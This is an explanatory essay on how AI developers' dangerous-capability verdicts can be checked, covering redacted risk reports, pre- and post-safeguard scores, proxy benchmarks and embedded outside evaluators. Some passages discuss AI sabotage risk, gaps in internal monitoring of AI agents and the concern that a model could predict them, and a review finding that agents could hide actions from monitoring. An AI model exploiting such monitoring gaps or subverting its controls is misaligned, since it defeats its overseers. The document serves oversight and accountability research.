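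The first half of that finding is more a precaution than a measurement. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 abilities because the model is broadly as capable as earlier ones that the company had conservatively treated the same way. Anthropic wrote about Mythos 5.1 that it is hard to say with full confidence whether any model passes the threshold. Its "yes" is therefore closer in meaning to OpenAI's "cannot rule out" than to OpenAI's "meets".

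Anthropic's summary gives reasons rather than scores for concluding that Opus 5.5 does not reach CB-2, so readers cannot tell how far below the threshold it is. Opus 5.5 performed much like Mythos 5.1, and experts who probed it found that it had not overcome the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. It struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature because it relied on abstracts, and made errors that users without the relevant expertise did not notice. The summary does give a score for AI research, where misuse is less of a worry. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8 per cent on a test built from engineering problems that Anthropic's staff had solved, and Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its researchers would score 85 per cent.

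The band between the two thresholds includes models of quite different ability. Anthropic places Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 there, although it considers Haiku 5.5 well below the other three at developing new biological weapons. The safeguards on Opus 5.5 also restrict some legitimate biology research, while those on Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 are narrower. Anthropic evidently finds the band too coarse for choosing a model's safeguards.

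The wording of the threshold has changed as well. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database that tracks companies' terms, CB-2 once concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. It now requires that a model be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, and it may be one, but a model could plausibly help the first kind of team a great deal without being able to replace the specialists. Anyone comparing verdicts from before and after the change needs to know which wording applied.

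*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* is an attempt by outsiders to check a CB-2 verdict from public evidence alone. It concerns the earlier model, but Anthropic's case for Opus 5.5 has the same weaknesses. The reviewers agree that Mythos 5.1 is probably below CB-2, but note that the verdict depends heavily on the judgement of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. In one automated RNA-design test, they estimate that human participants had two to ten times the model's resources, so Anthropic may have underestimated the model's abilities. They found no sign that Anthropic had asked any outside body to check the chemical and biological results, although it had done so for other risks.

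That is about as much as an outsider can learn from a verdict with reasons. The reviewers could judge whether the argument was sensible and spot a likely weakness in elicitation, but they could not tell whether a larger budget would have changed the answer.

### Before and after safeguards

A developer can also publish an accurate score for the wrong version of its model. If trained refusals cut A's score from 52 to 10, B needs the higher score, because the lower one measures only what a customer could get from the product by asking plainly.

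*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should publish a model's evaluation scores from both before and after safeguards are added. The score before safeguards estimates what someone could do if they stole the weights, retrained the model to comply, or found a prompt that gets past its refusals. The score after safeguards estimates what someone could do with the product as sold, and both estimates are only lower bounds.

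The right response depends on both a model's dangerous abilities and how reliably it refuses dangerous requests. A developer might safely release the weights of a model that lacks dangerous abilities. If that model readily complies with dangerous requests, the main concern is fixing its refusals before the next, stronger version. A model with dangerous abilities and reliable refusals may be suitable for sale through a controlled service if nobody can steal it. A model with dangerous abilities and weak refusals needs stronger safeguards before any kind of release.

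In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen and colleagues (2025) illustrated this with four models that are now old. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough not to set off refusals, then rewrote the questions as dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o each answered 70 to 75 per cent of the questions correctly, but o1 complied with fewer than 15 per cent of the dangerous requests, while GPT-4o complied with half. Neither test alone would have shown that the two models had similar knowledge but different compliance rates. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that the cut-offs they used to sort the models, 60 per cent for knowledge and 20 per cent for compliance, were arbitrary.

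A version of the model "before safeguards" may not exist, because developers often train a model to be useful and to refuse in the same stage. They then have to build a helpful-only version for the test. Bowen and colleagues found that models Meta had described as running "without guardrails" still refused some requests, and such refusals lower a model's score.

Publishing both scores also has a drawback, because a league table of compliance rates would show attackers which model is easiest to misuse. Bowen and colleagues accept that security may justify some secrecy. They would require developers to give both sets of results to approved government bodies, and they ask that the public be told at least whether a model exceeded thresholds set in advance.

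Developers now publish some of each. Anthropic evaluated Opus 5.5 without the additional safeguards in its products. OpenAI reported Astra's attack scores under Daybreak Blue, and said the model refused 91.5 per cent of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack scores and refusal rate come from different tasks, so subtracting one from the other wouldn't show how much the safeguards achieve. The protection also depends on how many times an attacker tries. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, ten attempts would have a 59 per cent chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI's products have further layers of protection, but attackers seldom stop after one try. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore includes a measure that counts the model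 as safe only if it withstands every attempt up to a given number.

### Testing something harmless instead

A developer that can't publish its dangerous tasks may be able to publish a proxy test, which consists of harmless tasks whose scores are meant to track a dangerous ability. If the proxy works, anyone can read the questions and rerun the test, which answers many of B's doubts about the marking.

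An early example is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity released in 2024. Bowen and colleagues took their chemistry questions from it. The questions cover knowledge close to the dangerous kind, such as preliminary steps and neighbouring subjects, and its makers filtered out sensitive material before publication. This filtering makes the test safe to publish but also limits it, because it removed the questions closest to real weapons work. A model can also know the surrounding chemistry and still be unable to plan or carry out that work.

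Hacking tests come closer to the real task because testers can use flaws that have already been patched. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes three such tests and how Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview performed on them.

ExploitBench contains 41 repaired flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Chrome. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the repair, and must build an attack. A program then checks for 16 abilities in five tiers, from reaching the flaw to running any code the attacker chooses. To stop a model from reusing a memorised address, the program replays the strongest attacks with memory arranged differently each time. Mythos Preview reached the top tier on 21 of the 41 flaws. Anthropic ran the tests on its own models and gave the transcripts to the benchmark's makers, who verified the results.

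ExploitGym is broader, with 898 repaired flaws in widely used software, including the Linux kernel. The model must break into a running target and retrieve a secret string. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks (17 per cent) by using the intended flaw, or 226 (25 per cent) if break-ins through other flaws also count. Anthropic says that Mythos 5.1 itself judged whether its attacks had used the intended flaw, which is not ideal if a trigger depends on the total.

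SCONE-bench measures how much money a model can steal, in simulation, from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer digital money. Its updated version has 12 cases, all reported after the models' training data ends. Mythos Preview stole $35 million, about 75 per cent more than the next model, largely because it was the only one to exploit every contract. Because the score is in dollars, one contract that holds a lot of money can count for more than several that hold little.

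A high score on any of these tests is real evidence of skill at attack, but a trigger based on such a test also requires the relation between the proxy and the danger to hold for the next model as well as the last. That relation can fail in several ways.

The simplest problem is that models reach the top of the scale. In May 2026 Mythos Preview took over V8 in about half of the ExploitBench cases, and by September Astra had a perfect score. A stronger successor can't score higher, so ExploitBench no longer separates a model at the threshold from one far beyond it. It may still serve as an early warning, since a model that fails it is unlikely to be good at the harder work.

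Published questions can leak into training data and inflate the score. OpenAI wrote its 20 newer cases to avoid this, but they will also become less reliable over time. A developer could also deliberately lower the score by training a model to forget the facts in the questions while keeping the planning skills that a weapon-maker would find more useful.

The relation can also change without anyone interfering. Suppose earlier models scoring 70 on a proxy usually solved about 50 of the secret tasks. A then teaches a new model to use laboratory software. Its knowledge of chemistry hasn't improved, so it still scores 70 on the proxy, but it solves 65 of the secret tasks. B, watching only the proxy, sees no change. To catch this, somebody has to keep running the secret tasks and compare the two scores for each new model, so the proxy can reduce the number of people who need to see the dangerous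 test but can't replace the test.

Another option is to publish the scores and keep the questions private. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the security firm Gray Swan, does this for 17 tests. Gray Swan writes the tests and runs them on new models, and it keeps the questions private so that they stay out of training data. For the invented trigger, this would remove one large doubt, because the same outsider would mark A, B and C on the same questions. The three would have to trust Gray Swan instead, which also works with some of the developers it tests. OpenAI and Anthropic both describe using its attacks or tools on their own models.

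In November 2026 the tracker listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 2.9 per cent for biological misuse and Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 6.2 per cent. These figures are the chance that one attempt gets past the safeguards, not the chance that the model could help to build a weapon. The tracker's chemical test works the same way, and another test measures how often models cheat on ordinary tasks. A weak model that answers everything would do worse on the biological test than a very capable model that refuses almost everything, even though only the capable model might be near a trigger.

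## Redacted reports and how the redactions are checked

If B sees only a total, B has to trust A's methods, grading and honesty. A redacted report shows B much more of the reasoning. A writes a full report and gives it to a few readers. Everyone else gets a version in which A has removed some passages, marking and explaining each cut. Someone who has read both versions then publishes an opinion on the cuts.

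The marks are useful because B wouldn't know to ask about an awkward passage that A dropped without a trace. B can see from a mark in the section on elicitation that A's claim to have got the model's best performance rests partly on hidden evidence. The reasons given for the redactions are less useful, because A writes them and B can't compare them with the missing text. B has to rely on the person who has read both versions to do that.

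### METR's review of five cuts

The fullest public example concerns sabotage by an AI model rather than weapons. In early 2026 Anthropic assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 might, acting on its own, contribute to a later catastrophe, for example by hiding flaws in code or corrupting the training data of future models. Anthropic says it cut some passages from its *Sabotage Risk Report* because they would directly increase the risk of misuse, and others because they would reveal commercially sensitive information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". The full version was available to Anthropic's technical staff and to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

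METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) applies four criteria to the redactions. Scope is the general nature and extent of what is missing. Justification is whether METR agrees with the stated reasons for the redactions. The balancing test weighs Anthropic's legitimate interests against society's interest in transparency. Materiality is whether any redaction is relevant to a substantive disagreement between METR and Anthropic.

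Anthropic made five redactions. It labelled four as protecting intellectual property. METR thought those labels appropriate, although one of the four passages was commercially sensitive rather than intellectual property. Anthropic attributed the fifth to public safety. METR would have labelled it "public safety and operational security", presumably because the passage also concerned Anthropic's own defences.

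METR concluded that publishing any of the five redacted passages would have had some downside for Anthropic and would not have much improved the public's understanding of the risk. It thought Anthropic could have released some information from one of them with little downside. The redacted text did not greatly influence METR's conclusions, and METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible.

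The materiality criterion is narrower than it sounds, because it covers only cuts that bear on a disagreement the reviewer has. Suppose A cuts the logs that show its model solved 52 tasks, and the reviewer reads them and finds them convincing. The reviewer has no disagreement, so the cut passes, even though B now has only the reviewer's word that the model solved them. For a capability trigger, it would be more useful to ask whether someone with only the public version could reach the same verdict.

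The five redactions were small and mostly made for commercial reasons, so they are also an easy test of the method. Anthropic could safely publish most of its evidence about sabotage. In a report on whether a model can help make a pathogen, A would have to black out the transcripts that answer the question, and B would depend far more on the reviewer.

The process was fairly quick, but too slow for a trigger. METR received the draft on 11 February and sent its updated review to Anthropic for clearance on 4 March, when Opus 4.6 had already been public for weeks. If A's true score were 63, A could keep scaling throughout a review that long. Anthropic also revised its report in response to METR's comments, and the revisions removed two significant objections and six minor ones. METR (2026) published reviews of both versions and advised readers to use the first review, because it covers the report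 as METR originally received it.

### Answers outside the report

Anthropic privately answered more than two dozen questions from METR. METR did not review whether each answer should have gone into the published report. This is a serious gap, because the private answers seem to have changed METR's findings more than the five redacted passages did.

METR at first made a significant objection to how Anthropic checked its training tasks for incentives to seek power, but downgraded it to minor after Anthropic described the results and some further checks. It withdrew another objection once Anthropic explained why Opus 4.6 refused to help with safety research less often than earlier models. Readers can see that METR changed its position, but they can't read the explanations Anthropic gave it. The review did make some private facts public, including that the automated check had failed to run on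 4 per cent of the training tasks and that a test of the model's ability to carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems.

A developer could therefore write a report with little detail and no redactions, answer the reviewer's questions privately, and still do well on all four criteria. METR partly addressed this by labelling the points that private correspondence had resolved. A reviewer could go further and list, at least by subject, every private fact its verdict depends on.

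Anthropic also had to approve the review. Under a non-disclosure agreement, it could ask for cuts, and METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how scale and training had changed since the previous model. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, which limited METR's independence.

Lawmakers also run into unmarked gaps, which a reviewer who looks only at marked cuts would miss. In a letter to Anthropic about security incidents during its model tests, US Representative Casar listed questions that the company had not fully answered (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). They included which models and what period Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs covered, and whether the three incidents it had disclosed were the only ones.

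### The pilot and the May 2026 review

METR first tried this kind of review on a pilot report about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic (2025) asked METR and its own Stress-Testing Team, a group of critics, to comment on the redactions. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the redacted passages described how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how the models differ across generations, and the state of its internal research. METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred, which gave readers some assurance about the rest of the text.

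In the pilot, some of the hidden evidence did affect METR's assessment. Anthropic had redacted the information it used to rule out a dramatic jump in ability between models, and METR recommended that it publish a summary. In the final version, Anthropic disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of the growth in "effective compute", or computing power adjusted for better training methods, and some details of how Opus 4 and 4.1 differed. It kept the estimate and the details hidden, and METR thought that was right. A could treat its elicitation methods the same way, by telling B that the reviewer had seen every prompt and a sample of failed attempts, without publishing any of them.

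METR also asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions behind its argument, and published the checklist without the answers. This is an easy way to show B what the reviewer asked.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (May 2026) assessed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on the danger of AI automating research. METR had no specific redactions to judge, but it found the report's evidence inadequate to support Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion only because of evidence that had appeared elsewhere since the model's release. This report made a weaker case than the version with five redactions.

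Anthropic did redact other parts of the February report. The table of contents lists one appendix only as "[Appendix redacted]", between an entry on protection levels and another on the security of model weights. An outsider can guess the subject from the neighbouring entries, but cannot tell whether the appendix matters to the report's conclusions.

### Anthropic's rules

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force since 8 July 2026, reasons for redaction "include but are not limited to" complying with the law and protecting intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. Anthropic must disclose that each redaction exists. It also aims to give a brief reason, but warns that this will often be "very high-level".

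At least 200 employees must receive the full text. Other staff with regular clearance get a version with minimal cuts. Before July, the policy promised them the full text too, but Anthropic decided that some information might be both important to its risk assessment and too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. Those who receive the full text can check whether the public version is misleading. They can report a breach of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation, but none of this entitles them to tell B what was cut.

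Anthropic has to arrange an outside review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A highly capable model is one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. A report is significantly redacted if someone with only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the board, the officer responsible for the policy or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (an oversight body separate from the board) can decide that a report is significantly redacted.

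The first condition does not cover weapons. If a model crossed the CB-2 threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons and Anthropic redacted the whole biology chapter, the policy would not automatically require an outside reader. The Trust has been able to request one since April 2026. It did not request one for the August 2026 Risk Report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

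In a full review, the external reviewer sees everything except material that Anthropic cannot share without breaking the law or weakening its legal rights. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days, which must cover METR's four criteria. The reviewer may not reveal confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size, but may otherwise criticise freely. In a risk report issued under version 3 of the policy, Anthropic also promised to ask every internal and external reviewer whether the redactions are appropriate.

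### What Anthropic cut in August 2026

Some redactions in the August report concern the system that monitors how people and AI agents use Claude inside the company. Anthropic published the system's sampling rates. One monitor samples 25 per cent of the potentially consequential actions taken through common coding tools, but only 0.2 per cent of most other internal traffic in which a model uses tools. The company also disclosed that the system misses some activity and that there are simple ways to disable it. It withheld the specific weaknesses to keep them out of search indexes and training data, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is.

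Anthropic most wants to keep the details of its monitoring system's weaknesses from a future version of Claude. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a blog post that condenses the monitoring section, includes Anthropic's worry that an AI with enough awareness of its situation could predict some of these weaknesses. Anthropic had asked several models to guess the most important ones, and none named those it was withholding. The concern about future models is a good reason to keep the details off the web, but a weak one for withholding them from a regulator who can store them offline.

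Anthropic also lists ten controls that protect its model weights, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access. It removed caveats to six of them without showing which six, ai.rud.is reports. Hiding the positions gives limited protection because so many controls had caveats. If every caveat describes a weak spot, a thief who picks one control at random will find one 60 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent if black bars marked the six. If only one control had a caveat, hiding its position would cut his chance from 100 per cent to 10 per cent.

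The most doubtful redaction removed an entire incident. Anthropic gave an instance of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft report misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. After 24 minutes, Claude judged that the missing incident was among the most informative about the model's alignment (how closely its behaviour matches what its makers intend), and argued that Anthropic could have published a more abstract account. The Next Web reports that Anthropic called Claude's criticisms fair but published the report without the incident.

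A company's own model is not an independent reviewer, but this criticism went against the company's interest and is specific enough for a person to check. thezvi was modestly reassured by the many embarrassing failures Anthropic disclosed, on the condition that it had not held back worse ones, which outsiders can't verify.

### What the law requires

Legislators have begun to regulate redactions. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety documents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act.

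New York's legislature passed its bill in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December in return for amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The table gives the June version for comparison because it was stricter about who could see the full text.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted grounds | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with the law | Public safety, trade secrets, employee or customer privacy, information that the law makes confidential or controls | Keeping safety and security measures effective, sensitive commercial information |
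| Duty to explain | Describe the character of each cut and the reason for it, as far as that reason allows | None | None for the public summary |
| Keeping the full text | Five years | As long as the model is in use, plus five years | Ten years for the supporting documents |
| Who sees the full text | No outsider automatically | The attorney general and the state's homeland security division, on request | The EU's AI Office |

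California does the most to help the public spot redactions. It also requires developers to keep the full text, so an investigator could later compare the two versions, which should discourage developers from inventing reasons for redactions. But nobody has to compare them when the redacted version is published. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives only summaries of developers' assessments of the risks from using their models internally.

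In the EU, by contrast, the AI Office gets the full reports, and officials must keep what they read confidential. The public may get only a summary, published where it is needed to assess or reduce the risk, and nobody has to mark what the summary leaves out.

B gains little directly from any of the three. None gives a rival the right to see A's evidence or requires someone who has read both versions to publish a verdict on the redactions, as METR did. B would need a government to read the full text and be willing to tell B whether A has met the trigger.

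### The bird-flu papers

Sharing a report's full text with only selected readers takes preparation, as biologists learned in 2011. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had made forms of the H5N1 bird-flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. They submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out methods and details that would let others repeat the work.

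The plan was to give the missing parts privately to scientists and health officials who needed them, for example to watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. No system for this existed. Somebody would have had to decide which laboratories qualified, hold the files and stop recipients from passing them on. Export controls further complicated the plan. They generally exempt public research, so restricting the papers could have meant obtaining licences to share them abroad. In February 2012 experts at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay, partly because they saw no practical way to set up restricted access in time.

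The advisory board reversed its advice in March, after reading revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. Its members had seen clearer accounts of what the experiments did and did not show, and had heard more about the experiments' value for monitoring the virus. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

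The board had partly changed its mind about the danger, so the reversal doesn't show that redaction couldn't have worked. But without a private channel, the practical choice was to tell everyone or almost no one. A, B and C have an easier task because their checkers are a few known organisations, not flu laboratories all over the world. They could name the readers of the full report and get any legal permissions before a model comes near 60.

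## Outside evaluators who see the evidence and publish a verdict

A, B and C could ask the people who read A's full report and comment on its redactions to also decide whether A's model has met the trigger, and to publish their answer without the evidence. A body that publishes a conclusion from confidential evidence is an intermediary. B then has to trust the intermediary instead of A, which is an improvement if the intermediary has less to gain from a wrong answer than A does and is skilled enough to find the right one.

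Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety. It therefore gives outsiders deep access and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions.

### From access to a stop

Suppose the three developers appoint an evaluator, E. Developer A gives E the secret tasks, a version of the model without trained refusals, A's prompts and tools, the test logs, and a list of every model A has trained. E reruns the test, tries to beat A's score with its own prompts, and checks whether A left a stronger model off the list. On an agreed date, E announces that the model has met the trigger, that it hasn't, or that E couldn't tell.

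The third answer, "could not tell", protects B. Without it, A could withhold evidence from E and still get a verdict of "not met". If the agreement treats "could not tell" as "met" after, say, two weeks, withholding evidence works against A.

When E announces "met", A stops because the agreement obliges it to and because B and C may drop their own restraint if it doesn't. The agreement also has to cover disputes. A should stop before it appeals, because otherwise it could keep scaling for as long as the appeal lasts.

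E also needs to see more than the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version, shortly before public release. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Tests at that stage would also come too late for the invented trigger, because A would already have done the training it promised not to do.

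For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to non-public information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, the company approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR then wrote a public report. The exercise assesses companies instead of single models, and METR designed it to be repeated periodically, not only when a product comes out. That suits B, which wants to know about A's best model, not the one A chose to submit. B would be less happy that A approves which non-public facts METR can disclose.

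### AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) showed in April 2026 how much an evaluator can publish without teaching anyone an attack. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI published these counts but not the commands the model used.

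The three complete attempts account for 96 steps, and an average of 22 over ten attempts makes about 220, so the seven failed attempts averaged nearly 18 of the 32 steps, just over half. Ten attempts is a small sample, so a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. This result would meet a trigger of "finishes the simulation at least once in ten attempts", but it couldn't establish whether the model meets a trigger of "finishes at least half the time".

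AISI also noted that its testers had told the model to attack and given it access to the network. The simulation had no human defenders or defensive software, and the model wasn't penalized for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concluded that the model can at least attack small, weakly defended systems, but couldn't say for sure whether it could attack well-defended ones. The model failed a second simulation aimed at industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so we can't infer much about its skill with the equipment. AISI also capped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Performance was still improving at the cap, so 3 in 10 is a lower bound.

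Readers have to trust AISI for the rest. Few could rerun the test, since Anthropic had given the model to only about 50 organisations, and even those would need AISI's simulated network. The counts don't show whether AISI discarded any attempts, whether the model took a shortcut the designers had missed, or whether AISI tested the strongest version Anthropic had. But AISI doesn't sell the model, and it ran several developers' models on the same simulation, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, so B gets a comparison that neither company could credibly have produced.

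### How far a verdict should move B

Suppose B thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that A's model has crossed the threshold. An honest evaluator misses 10 per cent of crossings and wrongly reports a crossing in 5 per cent of cases where there was none. There is also a 10 per cent chance that A has captured the evaluator, in which case the evaluator always reports "not crossed". Capture could involve a bribe, but it could also come from fear of losing access or a habit of seeing things as A's staff do.

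The chance of a "not crossed" report is then

if the model has crossed: 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19

if it has not: 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.955

and by Bayes' rule

P(crossed | "not crossed") = (0.2 × 0.19) / (0.2 × 0.19 + 0.8 × 0.955) ≈ 0.047

So one report lowers B's estimate from 20 per cent to about 5. A little over half of the remaining risk comes from the possibility of capture, although capture is unlikely. If B could rule out capture, the estimate would be 2.6 per cent.

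A second "not crossed" from an independent evaluator brings it down to about 1 per cent. To get that figure, B replaces 0.19 and 0.955 with their squares. But suppose A captures either both evaluators or neither, perhaps because both depend on A for access. Two reports then leave the chance at about 3 per cent:

if the model has crossed: 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 = 0.109

if it has not: 0.9 × 0.95² + 0.1 ≈ 0.912

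Hiring more evaluators of the same kind barely helps. A third brings the figure to 2.8 per cent, and five bring it back up to 3.0. Five honest evaluators would have a 23 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, so perfect agreement is a little suspicious. Honest mistakes also have to be independent. If both evaluators use A's prompts and tools, both will probably miss whatever A missed.

With two evaluators, the agreement must also say whose word stops A. Using the same figures and assuming independence:

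| A must stop if | Chance A stops after a real crossing | Chance A stops needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| A single evaluator reports "crossed" | 81% | 4.5% |
| Either of two does | 96% | 9% |
| Both of two do | 66% | 0.2% |

A will ask for the last rule and B for the middle one. B has the better argument where capture is the main worry, because A can keep scaling by capturing just one evaluator if both must agree, but has to capture both if either is enough.

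### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to using embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. By late November both companies had begun doing so, on different terms.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR started in October. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, Anthropic is building three tiers of access, and only METR is in the top one. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of these agreements, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* repeats further limits reported by TechCrunch. CNA's *External evaluators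 find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a shorter trial that OpenAI had already run over the summer with METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit.

| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with company hardware, office space and internal systems, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings, and METR can question the redactions in public |
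| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, limited to agreed claims, models and periods, and to staff whom OpenAI selects | Two reports, from which OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, 21 July to 11 August | One researcher each, accompanied on site and using OpenAI's devices | A broad summary, from which OpenAI could make cuts that the evaluators could not independently disclose |

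Of Anthropic's outside evaluators, SecureBio, which covers biological and chemical weapons, has the weakest right to publish. A developer will have the most to redact in this area, so B would depend most here on an outsider's freedom to disagree. Anthropic has said it will consider widening SecureBio's rights after the current review.

OpenAI says the first assessments under its four agreements concentrate on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. Apollo will examine whether models try to subvert their own controls, and METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. This work is useful, but a rival won't learn from it whether a model has crossed a weapons or cyberattack threshold. OpenAI also uses outsiders to test for dangerous capabilities,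 and the external tests it arranged for GPT-5 covered laboratory planning and offensive hacking, among other things.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, welcomes OpenAI's choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. Mowshowitz suspects that OpenAI is retreating from the pledge to the weaker accord commitments, but hopes he is wrong.

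Under one of Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. If the same rule governed a trigger and an engineer at A told E about an undeclared model that solves 63 tasks, E couldn't report the model on the engineer's word alone. E could still warn B, without giving a verdict, by reporting that A had refused to confirm something important.

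Small teams may also miss things. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," says Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. His firm is in the security business, which may bias him, but six people is a small team for that much material, and AI tools may not yet make up for it. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, quotes Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI calling the AI tools that investigators used to read the Hugging Face agents' records "super, super unreliable". A capability verdict requires less reading than a full audit because E can concentrate on one test and the list of models, but E might still have to examine much of the company to check that the list is complete.

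Even a tiny team can find weaknesses. The two researchers in the summer trial discovered several new ones in OpenAI's monitoring, including one that could have let AI agents hide hundreds of actions. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its working safeguards, but the researchers had not verified the fixes.

### What evaluators owe to the developer

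Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them, so an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. Reuters reported that both companies had also sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets, although a person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open.

An evaluator that takes no payment can still depend on companies for access. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies give it access and free use of their models. In its list of past evaluations, the ones marked "no company involvement" cover DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download. METR evaluated the leading closed models in partnership with their developers. When METR (2026) assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6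 Sol in June, it did so under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. METR disclosed this at the top of the page, so readers can take it into account.

Large firms may depend less on any one developer for income, but they can have other ties. The consultancy Accenture, one of Anthropic's evaluation partners, helps businesses and governments deploy AI. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic says that independent evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess, but concedes that there is no settled way to fund them and no standard for what they should see or how they should report it.

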